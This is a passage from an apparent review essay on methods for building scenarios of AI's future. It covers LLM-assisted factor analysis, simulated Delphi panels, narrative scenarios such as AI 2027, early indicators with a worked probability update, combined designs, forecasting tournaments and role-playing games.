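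The futures were fairly conventional. Ross later reported that the same matrix, left to settle, has one dominant ending, with emissions in line with net zero, a strong grid and high investment. That ending came from the scores, before any screening. The rest of the procedure also worked against breaks. Before the stakeholders saw any pathways, a screening step removed those with "large discontinuous shifts" that lacked a credible story, and the instructions favoured reaching net zero by 2050. No human panel scored the same factors, so it is unclear whether people would have produced more variety.

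*LLM Driven Processes to Foster Explainable AI* (Pehlke and Jansen, 2025) compares a model's analysis with one by people. The system, built on GPT-5, invents stakeholders, asks each for factors, merges the duplicates and scores each factor's influence on the others from 0 to 3, with a plus or minus sign. It then finds feedback loops and sorts the factors by how strongly they influence the others and are influenced by them. Pehlke and Jansen ran it 100 times on a logistics problem that human analysts had already studied. On average, it matched 55.5 per cent of the analysts' 26 factors and gave 57 per cent of the matched factors the same role. It therefore agreed with the analysts on both the factor and its role in only about eight of the 26 cases. The differences could be mistakes or useful additions, and a comparison with one human study cannot show which.

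Two studies simulate a Delphi panel, in which experts give their judgements in several rounds and can revise them after seeing the other experts' answers. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) replaces the experts with language models to forecast how generative AI will develop. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses both human and simulated experts to estimate how much an AI model adds to the risk in a scenario. Using both is the better design, because large gaps between the two panels can show where the simulated one needs checking.

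*Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4* (2026) gives more direct evidence of repetition. Experts could not tell the models' scenarios from human ones, but the models repeated themselves and wrote much the same futures for different time horizons. These models are several generations old, and newer ones have found original mathematical proofs, so the newer models can produce ideas that are not in their training data. But a computer can check a proof immediately, while nobody can check a scenario of 2032 until 2032. An easy experiment would be to ask a current model for "surprising" futures, since that one word made people's choices more extreme.

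### Acting before the evidence is clear

The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal, in April 2021, to entry into force, in August 2024. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence in nine months. If anything like that happened, a government that waited for automated coding before drafting a law would be far too late. Governments therefore have to act on scenarios, and may have to do so while most experts still disagree.

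Stories help persuade people in this position. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes an AI tool that helps people write personal stories about a policy risk, meant to make the risk feel close. It covers science funding and satellite security. Participants accepted about 17 per cent of the tool's 23,496 suggestions. The AI mostly supplied the plot and physical details, while the participants supplied fear and other emotions. Such a tool would presumably work as well for a false alarm as for a real danger, so it could help an organisation act without helping it choose the right risk.

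Users also need a sense of ownership over the scenarios. Persson, Amann and colleagues, in *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, designed a workshop in which generative AI helped participants create scenarios for the future of recycling in the Swedish town of Borås. They argue that people need to take part for the exercise to change how they think. A minister who receives eight finished scenarios from a machine may feel no more committed to them than NASA's leaders did to the set they rejected.

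Early indicators make it easier to act in stages. RIVM suggests linking each part of the analysis to something measurable, and finding a substitute where no direct measure exists. A good indicator is one on which the scenarios disagree. Suppose officials give rapid take-off a 20 per cent chance and choose a sign that they would expect to see in 80 per cent of take-off futures and 20 per cent of the others. If the sign appears, the chance rises to

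(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 50 per cent.

If the sign would also appear in half of the slower futures, the chance rises only to 29 per cent. Officials can agree in advance what to do at each level, such as drafting emergency powers at 30 per cent and using them at 60.

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project invited readers to forecast benchmark scores, company revenues, how much AI speeds up work, and public opinion. These would make reasonable indicators, but a team should track several. CFG's two yearly measures gave opposite signals about the pace of AI in 2025, so officials who followed only one could have been misled.

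### Combining the methods

CFG calls its own design "blended", and its work and that of the AI Futures Project suggest a sequence that draws on each method's strengths:

1. The team lists the factors, searches the combinations and records which ones it removes and why.
2. It groups the remaining futures and chooses a few that call for different decisions.
3. Writers turn each one into a story with dates, and note any step they cannot make believable.
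4. Modellers check the dates against computing power and the strength of feedback, and give a range for each.
5. The team chooses indicators on which the stories disagree, and decides what each reading should trigger.

If an event fits none of the stories, the team should return to the first step. CFG carried out the first three steps and then added yearly figures to its stories. CFG's *The future of AI* describes these figures as directional insights rather than precise predictions. The AI Futures Project's forecasts of automated coding also came too late to change its plot. In both cases the numbers mostly came after the stories. Building a rough model before writing the stories would take little effort and would reveal impossible dates earlier.

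Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024), in *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, propose a different combination, in which a team writes one set of scenarios about AI and another about the world, then inserts each AI scenario into the different worlds. They illustrate this by imagining an atomic bomb in the early 1930s, during the Depression and as Hitler came to power, when the same weapon might have had very different effects. This shows why timing matters, but five AI scenarios, four worlds and two arrival dates already make 40 cases, so a team would again need a rule for choosing among them.

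The case for these combined designs rests on reasoning, since nobody has tested one against a plain narrative or a plain factor table. The extra steps could also further slow an already slow exercise.

### Stories, tables, forecasts or games

People who prefer stories argue that writing one exposes wishful thinking, because the writer has to explain how each step leads to the next. In "Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy" (October 2025), Joshua Turner and Kokotajlo called for stress-testing policy proposals in this concrete way. There is experimental evidence that stories change people's advice, and the record of *AI 2027* is encouraging, but the claim that stories improve AI policy is still unproven.

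CFG chose a factor table because AI involves more uncertainties than two axes can represent, and because experts disagree about how capable it will become. Abdelwahed and colleagues add that a program that does not rank futures by likelihood does not favor familiar ones. The limit of two axes follows from simple arithmetic, but the evidence that a search finds discontinuities in AI is much weaker, because CFG's filter removed some plausible futures and the war test was written with hindsight.

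Supporters of forecasting have stronger experimental results, though these concern new ventures, which are common and soon succeed or fail, rather than breaks, which are rare. University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* reports that AI predicted how ventures would do better than people did, and that adding human judgement made the forecasts worse. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) argues that companies should care about this because they can improve their foresight but not their luck. Automated forecasts are also easy to refresh every week. People may gain less from using AI as an assistant. In *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, 348 people evaluated start-ups, some with a language model and some under time pressure. Both conditions changed how participants thought about the problem, but neither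 significantly affected their foresight.

Role-playing games suit the parts of AI's future that depend on rivals reacting to one another, such as a race between governments. Players can make moves that a writer working alone would not choose, and officials get practice at deciding with too little information. Green's students forecast conflicts well by playing the parties involved, which is evidence for this use. Whether games help people foresee technical change is untested, and each game, like a single story, follows only one path.
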